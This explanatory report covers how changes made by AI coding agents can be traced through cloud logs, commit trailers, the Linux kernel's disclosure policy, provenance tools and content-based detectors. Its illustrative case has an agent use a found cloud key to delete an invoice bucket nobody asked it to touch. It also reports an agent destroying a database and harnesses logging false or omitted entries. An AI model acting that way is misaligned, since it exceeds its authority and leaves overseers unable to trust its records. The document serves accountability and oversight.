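# Attributing actions to AI agents in shared software and infrastructure

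## What does it take to attribute a change to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files or calling online services, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Companies let agents write code, change cloud resources and operate other software. Attributing a change means linking it to the agent run that made it, the settings of that run, and the people and organisations behind it. Investigators need this information to find the cause of a fault and prevent it from recurring. It is often hard to get because most systems record which account made a change, and agents frequently work through a person's account.

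In an invented example, Alice, an engineer at a small company, had a coding agent on her laptop. Her employer had chosen the product, set its permissions and written the standing instructions that the agent loaded at every start. One Tuesday afternoon, Alice asked the agent to tidy the company's cloud account and went into a meeting. The agent found her cloud key in a file on the laptop, listed what was in the account and deleted nine resources that looked unused. One was a storage bucket (a container for files in the cloud) that held the company's invoices. Meanwhile, a second session of the same agent was correcting the billing program in another window. Alice had also deleted an old test bucket by hand that morning. On Wednesday, a colleague opened the cloud company's access log. The entry for the invoice bucket showed the time (14:32), the operation, the network address, the key's identifier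 and only one person's name, Alice's. The entry for the bucket she had deleted by hand was identical except for the time and the bucket's name.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports a real accident of this kind, involving Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using a coding agent to update a website. Real access logs also look much like Alice's. *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, AWS's documentation for its cloud access log, gives a sample entry for a request made with a user's ordinary credentials. The entry has fields for the type of identity, the account number, the key and the user name. Another part of a log entry gives the client program, but a person and an agent can both use the same command-line tool. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al., 2025) says that systems often log an agent's call in a form that looks the same as the user's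 own. An agent's use of a person's own credential is usually called impersonation.

One exception is the managed servers AWS runs to connect agents to its cloud through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models tools. These servers mark every call they pass on, so access rules can treat it as AI-driven. Commands that an agent runs in Alice's own terminal don't go through these servers, so they don't get this mark.

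### The links from a deletion back to a request

To get from the missing bucket to a full account of what happened, the colleague has to join six things.

| Link | In Alice's case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The deletion of the invoice bucket at 14:32 | Nobody can establish what changed, or when |
| Credential | Alice's cloud key | The search has no starting point, and the company does not know which key to cancel |
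| Session: one continuous run of an agent on a task | The tidying run, as opposed to the billing run | Two runs, or a run and a person, look like one actor |
| Configuration: the model version, standing instructions, tools, permissions and surrounding software | The employer's instructions and permissions, and the agent version on the laptop | Nobody can find out why the agent chose to delete, or which other laptops have the same fault |
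| Operator: whoever deploys the agent and controls its settings and credentials | Alice's employer | An outside victim has nobody to contact |
| Requester: the person whose instruction started the task | Alice | Nobody can compare the deletion with what someone asked for |

The step from action to credential is the easiest. AWS describes an administrator who finds an unexpected bucket deletion under temporary credentials, then searches for an earlier entry with the same key identifier to see who obtained them. This works because one company wrote both entries and included the identifier in each. The next step is harder because Alice's session ran on her laptop, where the cloud company could not see it. The colleague needs another record, such as the agent's transcript, and a detail that appears in both that record and the cloud log. The only matching detail may be the time, which is weak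 evidence if two sessions were running at once.

For this reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends agent identifiers that distinguish individual running instances, not only models or types of agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports a discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, about how imprecisely existing practice distinguishes the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy.

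A configuration also cannot replace the record of a session because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, it can show what an agent could do but not what it did. The settings on Alice's laptop would show that the agent was free to delete any bucket, but not whether it deleted any.

An agent's operator is obvious inside the company that runs it but can be hard to identify from outside. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion on July 16, 2026; according to *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026), OpenAI linked its own agents to the intrusion on July 20. The requester also becomes hard to identify when agents pass work to each other. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that hands a task to another, which runs a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service. If the log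 contains only the last agent's call, it identifies the immediate actor but no one behind it. The paper also proves that when a rule depends on a field missing from the relevant records, nobody can decide from those records whether the agent complied, however many other events they contain.

### Identity, permission and responsibility

The cloud company's systems worked correctly when they deleted the bucket. The request carried the identifier of Alice's account (identification). Before the deletion, the company checked that the sender held the matching secret (authentication) and confirmed that the account was allowed to delete buckets (authorisation).

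Attribution begins afterwards, when someone tries to establish who or what was using the account. Responsibility is a separate question. Law and contracts determine whether Alice, her employer or the provider (the company that supplies the model or the agent product) should answer for the loss, with the technical record as one input.

People confuse these ideas. Flanagan notes that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether it should be allowed to, and that an agent can show that it has authority without anyone learning who granted it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has separate headings for identification, authentication, and authorisation, and another for auditing and non-repudiation. Non-repudiation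 means that a party cannot plausibly deny an action later. Alice can truthfully deny deleting the invoices, but an engineer who had deleted them by hand could also claim that an agent did it, and the access log would not show the company which account was true.

### Why a service account used to be enough

Companies automated their cloud work for years with less trouble of this kind. They usually do it with a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose Alice's employer had cleaned up with a nightly script that deleted any bucket tagged "temporary" after ninety days. The log entry would contain the script's account name, and the colleague could open the script and find the line that deleted the invoices. Ory's *Your audit log says the service account did it*, a blog post from a company that sells identity software for agents, says this worked because a fixed program's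 permissions and its behaviour were "the same statement written twice".

An agent chooses its steps while it runs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older software agents, which had a predefined set of actions, with current ones, which turn a goal in ordinary language into a plan, choose tools based on the tools' descriptions and revise the plan as results come back. Alice's request did not mention buckets, and the same request on another day might have led to different deletions, so the colleague cannot tell from the request what the agent did. This unpredictability also makes it hard to limit the account's permissions in advance. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set "least privilege", meaning only the permissions a task needs, when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions at deployment.

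Ory has a product to sell, and the contrast is a little too neat, because scripts had bugs too and several of them often shared an account. A service account would still help Alice's company, because the log would at least distinguish the agent's actions from hers. AWS recommends dedicated identities for agents and advises against reusing human credentials. But the tidying and billing sessions would still look alike under one service account, and if one went out of control, cancelling the account's key would stop both. The account also couldn't be traced back to Alice's request. The usual proposal for solving this last problem is delegation, in which a credential names both the agent and the person it acts for.

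### Commits, hashes, keys and tokens

Much of what agents change is code, which software teams keep in a shared history. A commit is one saved set of changes in that history, with a message and an author's name. The name is plain text from the settings of whoever made the commit. The message may include a label, a line stating that an agent took part, which anyone can add or remove. A pull request is a proposal to merge commits into the shared version, which colleagues can review. An automated build then turns the code into a working program, usually on a machine no one is operating at the time.

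A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so an edited entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

Digital signatures use a key pair, which is two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key to sign a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that content. The public key doesn't identify its owner, so an issuer signs a certificate stating which person, company or program the key belongs to.

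An access token is a string that a program presents with its requests to show that an authorisation server has granted it some permission. Many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them.

### Four grades of evidence

Suppose the colleague wants to know whether the agent deleted the bucket, and under which instructions. The weakest evidence is the agent's own account, whether in its closing message to Alice or in the transcript on her laptop. The transcript comes from the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) write in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the IETF, that an agent which records itself can produce useful telemetry but cannot by itself give a third party non-repudiation. This kind of evidence is also the usual kind. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined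 sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record.

If the transcript is signed, the colleague can check that it came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the transcript was true when written. Dai and colleagues tested this limit with a hash chain, which protects a record in a similar way. They added one to the record of aider, a coding harness, and made the harness write false entries as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

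Remote attestation adds evidence of what software a distant machine is running, backed by hardware or a platform maker's key. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, it ties a record to the software and configuration in place when the action happened. For Alice's laptop, it could show whether the approved harness was running with the employer's instructions. An approved harness with a logging fault would still pass the check, so attestation would not show that the harness's logs are accurate.

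The strongest grade is a record made by an independent party, outside the control of the agent and its operator. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness that logged its calls to the model and its actions on the environment, two steps no harness can avoid. They then compared the ledger with the record being checked, in both directions. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm on 84 clean records. Independence has limits, and Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if operators collude across all the roles.

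Alice's company already holds evidence of this strongest grade, because the cloud company's log is independent of the agent. But the log establishes only that someone used Alice's key to delete the bucket at 14:32. It contains nothing about the session, the configuration or the request, so grades apply to single links. For example, the evidence for the deletion can be an independent record while the evidence for the session behind it is a text file on a laptop. Zhao's teaching case has an example of a proper match, an email for which three logs, written separately by the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway, agree on the recipient and the hash of the attachment.

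### How attribution fails

Omission leaves the fewest traces, because the record never contained the event. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omitted events without any tampering. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. No signature can expose such a gap, and Zhao gives a proof that also applies to the bucket. In one possible history, the agent deleted eight test resources, all with permission. In another, it also deleted the invoice bucket and left that deletion out of its log. The signed log is the same in both, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict. Either "complied" or "violated" would be wrong in one of the histories, so the only sound answer is that the log is not enough to determine which occurred.

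Evidence can be removed later, as when someone deletes a label from a commit message or resets the laptop that held the transcript. In Zhao's case, a storage migration destroys the server log that would have shown whether a person had approved an email. Zhao treats the email as undecidable, since a person may have approved it even though no record remains, and reports the lost log as a separate failing.

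Forgery adds a record of something that never happened, such as an agent's label on a commit that a person wrote alone. Careful reading often misses doctored records. When Dai and colleagues gave people records with one entry removed, changed or invented, at least two of the three readers noticed the tampering in 37% of cases.

If someone steals credentials, the record can identify the account correctly but be wrong about who used it. NIST's blog post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*, notes that static keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. If an intruder had copied the key from Alice's laptop, the entry for the invoice bucket would again have looked the same, except perhaps for the network address.

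Shared accounts cause the same confusion without any crime. In another part of Zhao's case, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The log's valid signature is consistent with all three explanations. Identifying the sender requires another record that distinguishes the account's users, such as the gateway's identifier for the connecting program.

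## What do AI labels on commits tell us?

Alice's second session, the one correcting the billing program, ended in a commit. A commit has several places for names, so an investigator has more to go on than with the deleted bucket. The company's shared history might show the billing fix like this (CodeHelper is an invented agent):

```
Author:     Alice Moreno <alice@example.com>
Committer:  Ben Osei <ben@example.com>

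billing: round tax once per invoice

Rounding each line separately made some totals a cent too high.

Co-authored-by: CodeHelper <agent@codehelper.example>
Assisted-by: CodeHelper:model-4.2
Signed-off-by: Alice Moreno <alice@example.com>
```

| Line | Meaning | Usual source of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Alice made the change | The settings on Alice's laptop |
| Committer | Ben, who reviewed the change, added it to the shared history | The settings on Ben's laptop |
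| Title and explanation | What changed, and why | Alice or the agent |
| Co-authored-by | CodeHelper wrote part of the change | The agent product, or anyone who edits the message |
| Assisted-by | Alice used CodeHelper, running a model called model-4.2 | The agent product, or anyone who edits the message |
| Signed-off-by | Alice certifies that she has the right to contribute the code | Alice |

The last three lines are trailers, which are "name: value" lines at the end of a commit message. Git, the program that keeps the history, does not verify any of the names in a commit. *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* (Morrison, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes a Signed-off-by line as whatever the committer types. It also says "Any committer can paste any string" about the line that credits Anthropic's Claude as a co-author.

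People and programs rely on these names anyway. In April 2026, the security company Manifold Security showed that an AI code reviewer trusted a forged author name. If a reviewer relaxes its checks for a familiar name, attackers have a good reason to forge it.

### Who decides whether a label appears

According to *Agent Identity for Git Commits* (Poehnelt, 2026), agents such as Claude and Gemini use their user's Git identity by default. The author field of a commit would therefore contain the user's name whether the user or the agent wrote the code.

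Poehnelt's remedy is a separate bot account on GitHub, a site that hosts shared code. The agent enters the bot's name as author and committer of each commit, and uploads its work with a key that belongs only to the bot. The team can then find all the bot's commits with one search, limit which projects the bot can change, and require a person's approval for changes to sensitive files. GitHub checks the key at upload, so the account is more reliable evidence than the typed name, but the check only establishes which account uploaded the commit.

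The arrangement also depends on the agent following its instructions. In Poehnelt's setup, the agent starts by reading a file that instructs it to use the bot's identity. Alice's own keys remain on the laptop, so an agent that ignored the file could still commit as Alice. Poehnelt acknowledges that the "proper" approach would be to run agents in a sealed environment with no access to real credentials, but considers it too much work. As with any service account, two sessions that use the same bot account also look the same.

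A trailer can identify an agent even when the author field names only a person, but whether one appears depends on the product and its settings. Microsoft, for example, has repeatedly changed the default for labelling Copilot's work in Visual Studio Code, its code editor. Anyone who handles a commit before it reaches the shared history can also delete the trailer. Deleting it later is harder to hide, because Git computes a commit's hash partly from its message, so the new hash would not match the one in other people's copies.

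A commit may therefore lack a label because a person wrote the code alone, because the product did not add one, or because someone turned the label off or removed it. The commit does not show which of these happened.

### How the Linux kernel adopted a label and dropped it

The project that develops the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried a compulsory label on a large scale. Contributors email proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who review them and add them to the history. At a summit in late 2025, the maintainers agreed that a person must answer for every patch and that contributors should disclose their use of AI tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Levin, a kernel developer, turned this agreement into a policy document with a patch titled *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*.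 The patch also added a pointer to the project's README file so that AI tools would find the policy. The policy had shipped with Linux 7.0 by April 2026.

The policy had two main rules. The first, which is still in force, forbids agents to add a Signed-off-by line. Android's copy of the kernel's patch instructions explains that a contributor who adds this line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to pass it on as open source. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states that only humans can legally certify this. The person who submits a patch must review all AI-generated code, check its licensing, sign off personally and take full responsibility.

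The second rule asked for an Assisted-by line with the agent's name and the model version, followed by any specialised analysis tools. According to the kernel's general instructions, leaving the line out might impede a patch's acceptance, but Levin had not committed to enforcing the rule. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had been sceptical from the start. In January 2026, he argued that documentation would never fix poor AI-generated patches, because the people who send them do not label them.

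In March 2026, Hellström (2026) reported in *checkpatch: teach checkpatch about the Assisted-by: tag for AI-assisted patches* that the kernel's own program for checking patches also rejected the required line, because it looked for an email address where the policy calls for an agent and a model. In April, Bommarito (2026) submitted a correction, *checkpatch: recognize Assisted-by: tag*. Its message has two Assisted-by lines, one for Claude and one for OpenAI's Codex, each with a model version, and a sign-off by Bommarito. It is a good example of the policy working as intended, though a reader still cannot tell which agent contributed what.

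A dispute began on July 1, when Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, proposed replacing the agent and model names with "LLM", short for large language model. He argued that model names gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and little useful information. Theodore Ts'o supported the change because some developers might be using unreleased models whose names were not public (quoted in Chehab 2026, a reply on the kernel mailing list).

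Layton (2026) proposed going further in a patch titled *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, arguing that the labels produced flawed data and that it was unclear why the project was collecting them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, objected that developers wanted to know whether an LLM had been used and that the label was already useful for many patches. Other participants favoured a standard line because it is much easier to search for than a free-text description.

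A participant in the same discussion asked how much help should count as assistance, giving examples such as having a model write a whole patch in one attempt and having it write a patch that the contributor then reviewed carefully. The policy did not set a threshold. Setting one soon became even harder because, in August, the project announced funding to use Meta's models to review patches and to write and edit commit messages, as Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. If editing a message counts as assistance, readers can learn very little from an Assisted-by line about who wrote the code.

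On July 22, Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, wrote that at least one maintainer was stripping Assisted-by lines from patches before applying them. Corbet was circulating Brauner's proposal, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, for comment, and asked whether its shorter label would be enough to end the practice. Brauner (2026) had already written on the mailing list that most people in the discussion seemed to prefer removal and that it "already happens in practice". An investigator could recover a stripped label from the contributor's original email, but someone who looked only at the Git history would have no reason to search for it.

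The shorter format did reach the policy text. In September, a kernel developer's copy of the Linux kernel documentation included a request for "Assisted-by: LLM". On October 8, about thirty developers at the annual Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to drop the label altogether, as described in Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026).

The main reason was that too few people used it. LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, counted 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 development cycle, and 1,884 of them (about 10%) had an Assisted-by line. Nobody knows the true share of AI-assisted changes, but Dave Airlie, a maintainer, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs. Even if AI had helped with only half the changes, about four in five of those would have had no label. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose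 their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. Corbet told the meeting that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Thomas Gleixner suggested, half-jokingly, a "Not-assisted-by" line instead.

The next day, Levin posted a patch to remove the requirement. Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the label in July, now supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Laurent Pinchart argued that the project still needed to set clear expectations about AI, even if some contributors ignored them. Torvalds replied sarcastically that Pinchart should give up compilers and write in assembly code. He also said that contributors must understand what they submit, whatever tools they use.

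As of early November 2026, the Linux kernel documentation no longer has a section on attribution. It tells agents to write a detailed commit message and repeats that they must not sign off. The summit suggested that contributors describe their use of AI in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The commit therefore still names the person responsible for the code, but no rule now requires it to name the agent.

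### What an investigator loses without the model name

Suppose a provider discovers that one version of its model often writes code that mishandles memory. Under the kernel's original format, a maintainer could search the history for that version and recheck every matching commit. Under the July format, the search would return every labelled commit, whichever model had produced it. With no label, the maintainer would have to look through old emails or analyse the code.

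The agent's name is useful in addition to the model's, because the same model can run in different products. Hellström's example was a label for GitHub Copilot running a Claude model. If Copilot had passed the model faulty instructions, the model's name alone would have pointed the investigator to the wrong company.

But even the full format recorded only a small part of the agent's configuration. It left out the agent's standing instructions, tools and permissions, and had no session identifier. Two commits with the same label could therefore come from agents with very different settings. An investigator could use the label to choose which commits to examine first, but not to establish why an agent made a mistake.

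The labelled commits are also a poor sample of AI-assisted commits. They came from contributors who knew the rule and were willing to follow it, and who may have reviewed their code more carefully than others. Comparing defect rates in labelled and unlabelled commits could therefore make AI-assisted code look safer than it is. The unlabelled group would also contain a lot of AI-assisted code.

This weakens a complaint in LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) that removing the labels will leave nobody readily able to determine whether AI-generated code caused a defect. For most of the kernel's recent history, nobody could determine that from the labels anyway. Removing them does lose information about the 10% of changes that had one, which the project could have avoided by making the label optional. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another participant in the July discussion, had shown that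 an agent could easily add a note of what it was used for, such as design, writing code or testing. Such a note would have helped reviewers without advertising a product, although it would not have identified a faulty model.

### Records of who wrote each line

A trailer applies to a whole commit, which may contain hundreds of lines. Several tools instead record which lines an agent wrote, as it writes them. Two examples are git-ai and the open-source agentdiff, which works with Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, Copilot and several other agents.

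agentdiff uses hooks, which are small programs that run automatically after a certain event. When an agent edits a file, a hook saves the time, the agent, the model, the session's identifier, the file, the line numbers and the start of the user's prompt. When the user commits, a second hook compares these entries with the lines in the commit and produces a final record in Agent Trace, a common format for such data. It signs the record if the user has set up a key. A third hook uploads the records to the shared project, where they sit alongside the code's history but outside the commits themselves.

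The session identifier would be the most useful addition for Alice's company. It would link the rounding fix to the billing session and distinguish it from any code written during the tidying session. It would not help with the deleted bucket, because agentdiff tracks only edits to code.

The records also have gaps. agentdiff records edits only if someone has installed its hooks on the machine and enabled it for the project. With Codex, it gets information on which files changed during a task, which is less precise than a report of each edit. In its sample output, lines without an agent's name appear as "human", so that label may mean only that no hook reported an agent, for example because the hook failed.

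A signature does not remove this problem, because the developer keeps the signing key on their own machine and could edit an entry before signing it. A project's branch protection rules never block agentdiff's records, which the tool's documentation presents as an advantage. Those rules normally stop people from changing important history without approval, so the records lack a safeguard that the code has. The records also reduce privacy, because anyone who can read the project can read the saved prompts unless the developer turns this feature off.

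Records like these also have to survive when teams rewrite their Git history. A rebase reapplies a series of commits on top of a newer version of the code, which gives every commit a new hash. A squash combines several commits into one. Trailers normally survive a rebase because Git copies the messages, but they survive a squash only if the combined message includes them. agentdiff gives each record its own identifier, independent of the commit's hash, and its documentation says that neither operation loses any records.

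That is useful, but the record is harder to keep accurate than to create. If Ben adds ten lines at the top of the billing file and Alice's commit then moves on top of his, line 40 in her record is line 50 in the file. The record helps only if a tool can still match the old line numbers to the new ones. agentdiff is also young software, at version 0.1.30, and its code is in an individual developer's GitHub account. A company that needs records for years would have to plan for the possibility that the project might end.

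### A proposal for verifiable names

Morrison's draft is meant to make the names in a commit message verifiable. It replaces the usual trailers with three others: "Acted-By" names the person or organisation responsible, "Executed-By" names a bot working with limited authority from that person or organisation, and "Drafted-With" names an AI model. Each name is a handle that software can look up through the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. A program that follows the draft must reject a commit that lists a model under "Acted-By", just as the kernel prohibits agents from signing off.

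The responsible person can also add a signature, and anyone can fetch the matching public key through the same directory. If reviewers insisted on a valid signature, it would be much harder to put someone else's name on a commit.

The draft adds much less evidence about the AI. Models have no keys in this scheme, and Morrison describes "Drafted-With" as information, not as a verifiable identity. The signature doesn't protect that line either, because it covers only the tree hash, a fingerprint of all the project's files at that commit. Someone could name a different model in "Drafted-With", or delete the line, without invalidating the signature. Alice's signature would prove that the holder of her key signed those files, but not which agent helped write them.

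Morrison chose the tree hash so that signatures would survive rewriting. A commit hash changes with every rebase or squash, while the tree hash stays the same as long as the files do. Signatures therefore survive only some rebases, and the draft's statement that the tree hash preserves attribution through rebases is too broad. If Ben has changed another file, rebasing Alice's commit on top of his changes the tree hash, and her signature no longer matches. When three of Alice's commits are squashed into one and nothing else has changed, the result has the same files as her third commit, so only that commit's signature still matches.

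One person at a company called Alter Meridian wrote the draft, and the IETF has not adopted it. The current version expires in February 2027. It leaves one part, a transparency log, for a future document. A transparency log is a shared record to which people can add entries but can't change existing ones without detection.

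## Can an unlabelled change be traced to an agent from its content?

Suppose Ben had deleted the AI trailers from Alice's billing commit before adding it to the shared history. An investigator would have only the 17-word message and the code. Researchers have trained programs, called detectors, to recognise an agent's work from this kind of evidence. Three studies from 2026 report very different results, mainly because their detectors had different tasks.

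All three studies draw on AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. For *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) built the first version by searching for a trace that each product leaves. They found Devin's work by its bot account and Claude Code's by the text "Co-Authored-By: Claude". For OpenAI Codex, Copilot and Cursor, they searched for branches (separate lines of work) whose names began with the product's name. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe a later version in *AIDev*, with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories (shared projects). It includes more detail on 33,596 pull requests from popular projects.

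AIDev also has a comparison group of 6,618 "human" pull requests. These are requests that the searches did not link to an agent, so some may contain unlabelled agent work.

### Telling five known agents apart

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) tested whether a detector could tell which of the five agents had written a pull request. Ghaleb used 33,580 requests from the subset and described each with 41 features, such as the length of the description, the share of commit messages with more than one line, and the density of comments in the code. Ghaleb trained the detector on four fifths of the requests, used it to classify the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every request had been classified.

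The detector's overall F1 score was 97.2%. F1 is high only when both precision (the share of a detector's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds) are high. For Claude Code, precision was 82% and recall was 57%. The overall score is still high because it weights each agent by its number of requests, and Codex wrote 65% of them. A simple average of the five agents' F1 scores is about 89%.

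The task was also easier than an investigator's because every request came from one of the five agents. The detector did not have to distinguish agents' requests from people's, and it would have attributed a request Alice wrote by hand to an agent.

Ghaleb had also left the labels in the text. The most useful feature overall was the share of commit messages with more than one line, which trailers increase. When Ghaleb removed the labels in a follow-up study, the share of Copilot's messages with more than one line fell from 55% to 2%. The January detector may therefore have partly learned which products add trailers.

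### Adding human work and unfamiliar agents

The follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), removed trailers, links to the tools, standard template text and the tools' names. Using only the remaining text of descriptions and commit messages, the new detector still identified the five agents with a weighted F1 of 0.947, compared with 0.973 when the labels were present. Most agents therefore have a recognisable way of describing their work. Claude Code was the exception, as its F1 fell from 0.717 to 0.446. Li and colleagues had used trailers to select Claude Code's pull requests for AIDev, so the higher score partly reflected how the sample was chosen.

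AgenTag turns each pull request into a point in a mathematical space, and training moves requests by the same agent closer together. A request far from every known group may come from an unfamiliar agent. Ghaleb tested this by training the detector on four agents at a time and holding back the fifth. The average ROC AUC was 0.837. This is the chance that the detector rates a random request from the held-back agent as more unfamiliar than a random request from a known agent. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ghaleb concluded that such a score was good enough to send requests for review, but not to decide who wrote them.

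In a separate test on equal numbers of agent and human requests, AgenTag distinguished agents from people with an F1 of 0.89. Its F1 was 0.85 with only the title and description, and 0.65 with only the code. On projects it had not seen in training, its F1 was 0.81.

### Single commits in realistic proportions

In *Agent or Human?* (October 2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues tried to classify single commits. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 repositories, from before and after coding agents became common. They identified the work of Claude Code by its trailer, and that of Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules by their accounts. After removing these labels, they tested detectors on about 2.7 million commits from June 2025 to August 2026, always in projects absent from the training data. According to the labels, agents made 5.9% of those commits.

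| Study | Task | Unit | Mix of cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaleb, January | Which of five agents? | Pull request | Agents only | F1 of 0.972 |
| Ghaleb, August (AgenTag) | Agent or human? | Pull request | Half agent, half human | F1 of 0.89 |
| Horikawa and colleagues, October | Agent or human? | Commit | 5.9% agent | Precision of 0.332, recall of 0.497 |

The best detector on the full test set used TF-IDF, a simple method that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one commit but rare in others. Its AUC was 0.859, but its precision was only 0.332, so about two out of three alarms were false.

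In 10,000 commits with the same share of agent work, 590 would come from agents and 9,410 from people. A recall of 0.497 means that the detector would find 293 of the 590. If those 293 make up 33.2% of its alarms, it must raise 883 alarms in total, so 590 are false. (It is a coincidence that this equals the number of agent commits.)

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 293 | 297 | 590 |
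| Human commits | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only 6% of the human commits, but there are 16 human commits for every agent commit, so most of its alarms are false. If half of the 10,000 commits came from agents and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would raise 2,485 correct alarms and about 313 false ones, for a precision of 89%. Testing a detector on equal numbers of human and agent commits can therefore make it look far more useful than it would be in a real project.

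Some summary scores have the same problem. The detector with a precision of 0.332 had a weighted F1 of 0.919, because humans wrote most of the commits and it usually classified those correctly.

Pull requests are also easier to classify because a request has a title, a description and often several commit messages, while a commit has only one message. When Horikawa and colleagues used equal numbers of agent and human commits, their best weighted F1 was 0.780. They compare this with the 0.769 that AgenTag achieved from commit messages alone, a close result under similar conditions.

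### Long messages and vendor templates

The detectors mostly recognised how agents describe changes. In a typical project, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human commits from the same period. Horikawa and colleagues found that a detector given only the message's word count and the numbers of lines and files changed had an AUC of 0.789. Their main detector, which used 32 features, had an AUC of 0.792.

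They then compared agent and human commits of similar size from the same project, programming language and month. For Claude Code, the TF-IDF detector's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600. When the detector used only the code, its AUC was 0.533, barely better than guessing.

The message on Alice's billing commit is much closer in length to the human median than to Claude Code's, so these detectors would probably miss it. A developer could get the same effect by telling an agent to write short messages. Human messages have also become longer since coding agents appeared, so length is a less useful clue.

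Vendor templates are another clue. In AgenTag's data, 97% of Copilot's pull requests begin with a commit called "Initial plan". Horikawa and colleagues removed such lines from the TF-IDF input because the lines work like labels. When they left these lines and the co-author trailers in, the AUC for distinguishing Copilot commits from human commits of similar size rose from 0.737 to 0.907. A detector that depends on a template can stop working when the vendor changes the template.

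### New agents and later months

An investigator may face an agent that was not in the detector's training data. Horikawa and colleagues simulated this by removing one agent from the training data, along with every project in which it appeared. When they removed Claude Code, their main detector's AUC on Claude Code commits was 0.702, and TF-IDF's was 0.524. Using a score threshold chosen on the known agents, the main detector flagged 0.5% of the 141,034 Claude Code commits, or about 700.

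Results were better for Cursor, Devin and Google Jules, with AUCs of at least 0.893, but the test included few of their commits. These agents may also have been easier to detect because the detector had learned from Claude Code's long messages.

AgenTag had to distinguish an unfamiliar agent from familiar ones, while Horikawa and colleagues' detectors had to distinguish an unfamiliar agent from people. AgenTag's AUC of 0.837 is therefore not evidence that a detector could find a new agent's work among human commits.

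Detectors also became less reliable over time. Horikawa and colleagues trained one on commits from June 2025 and left it unchanged. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August. It may have dipped because fewer Copilot commits followed the usual template. The share with an "Initial plan" line fell from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April and later recovered. A company using this detector to measure how much its staff relied on Copilot could have mistaken a change in the template for a change in use.

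The same detector found at most 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any later month. Training it on data up to July 2026 raised its August recall from 7.5% to 18.5%, but it would still miss most of the agent's commits.

### A language model as judge

In one test, a large language model distinguished agent commits from human ones about as well as TF-IDF, a simpler method. Horikawa and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-6-sol the messages and code of 2,000 agent commits and 2,000 human ones, with the labels removed, and had it score them. Given 16 examples, it reached an AUC of 0.802, compared with 0.799 for TF-IDF on the same commits. Some of these public commits may have been in the model's training data, which would have made the task easier.

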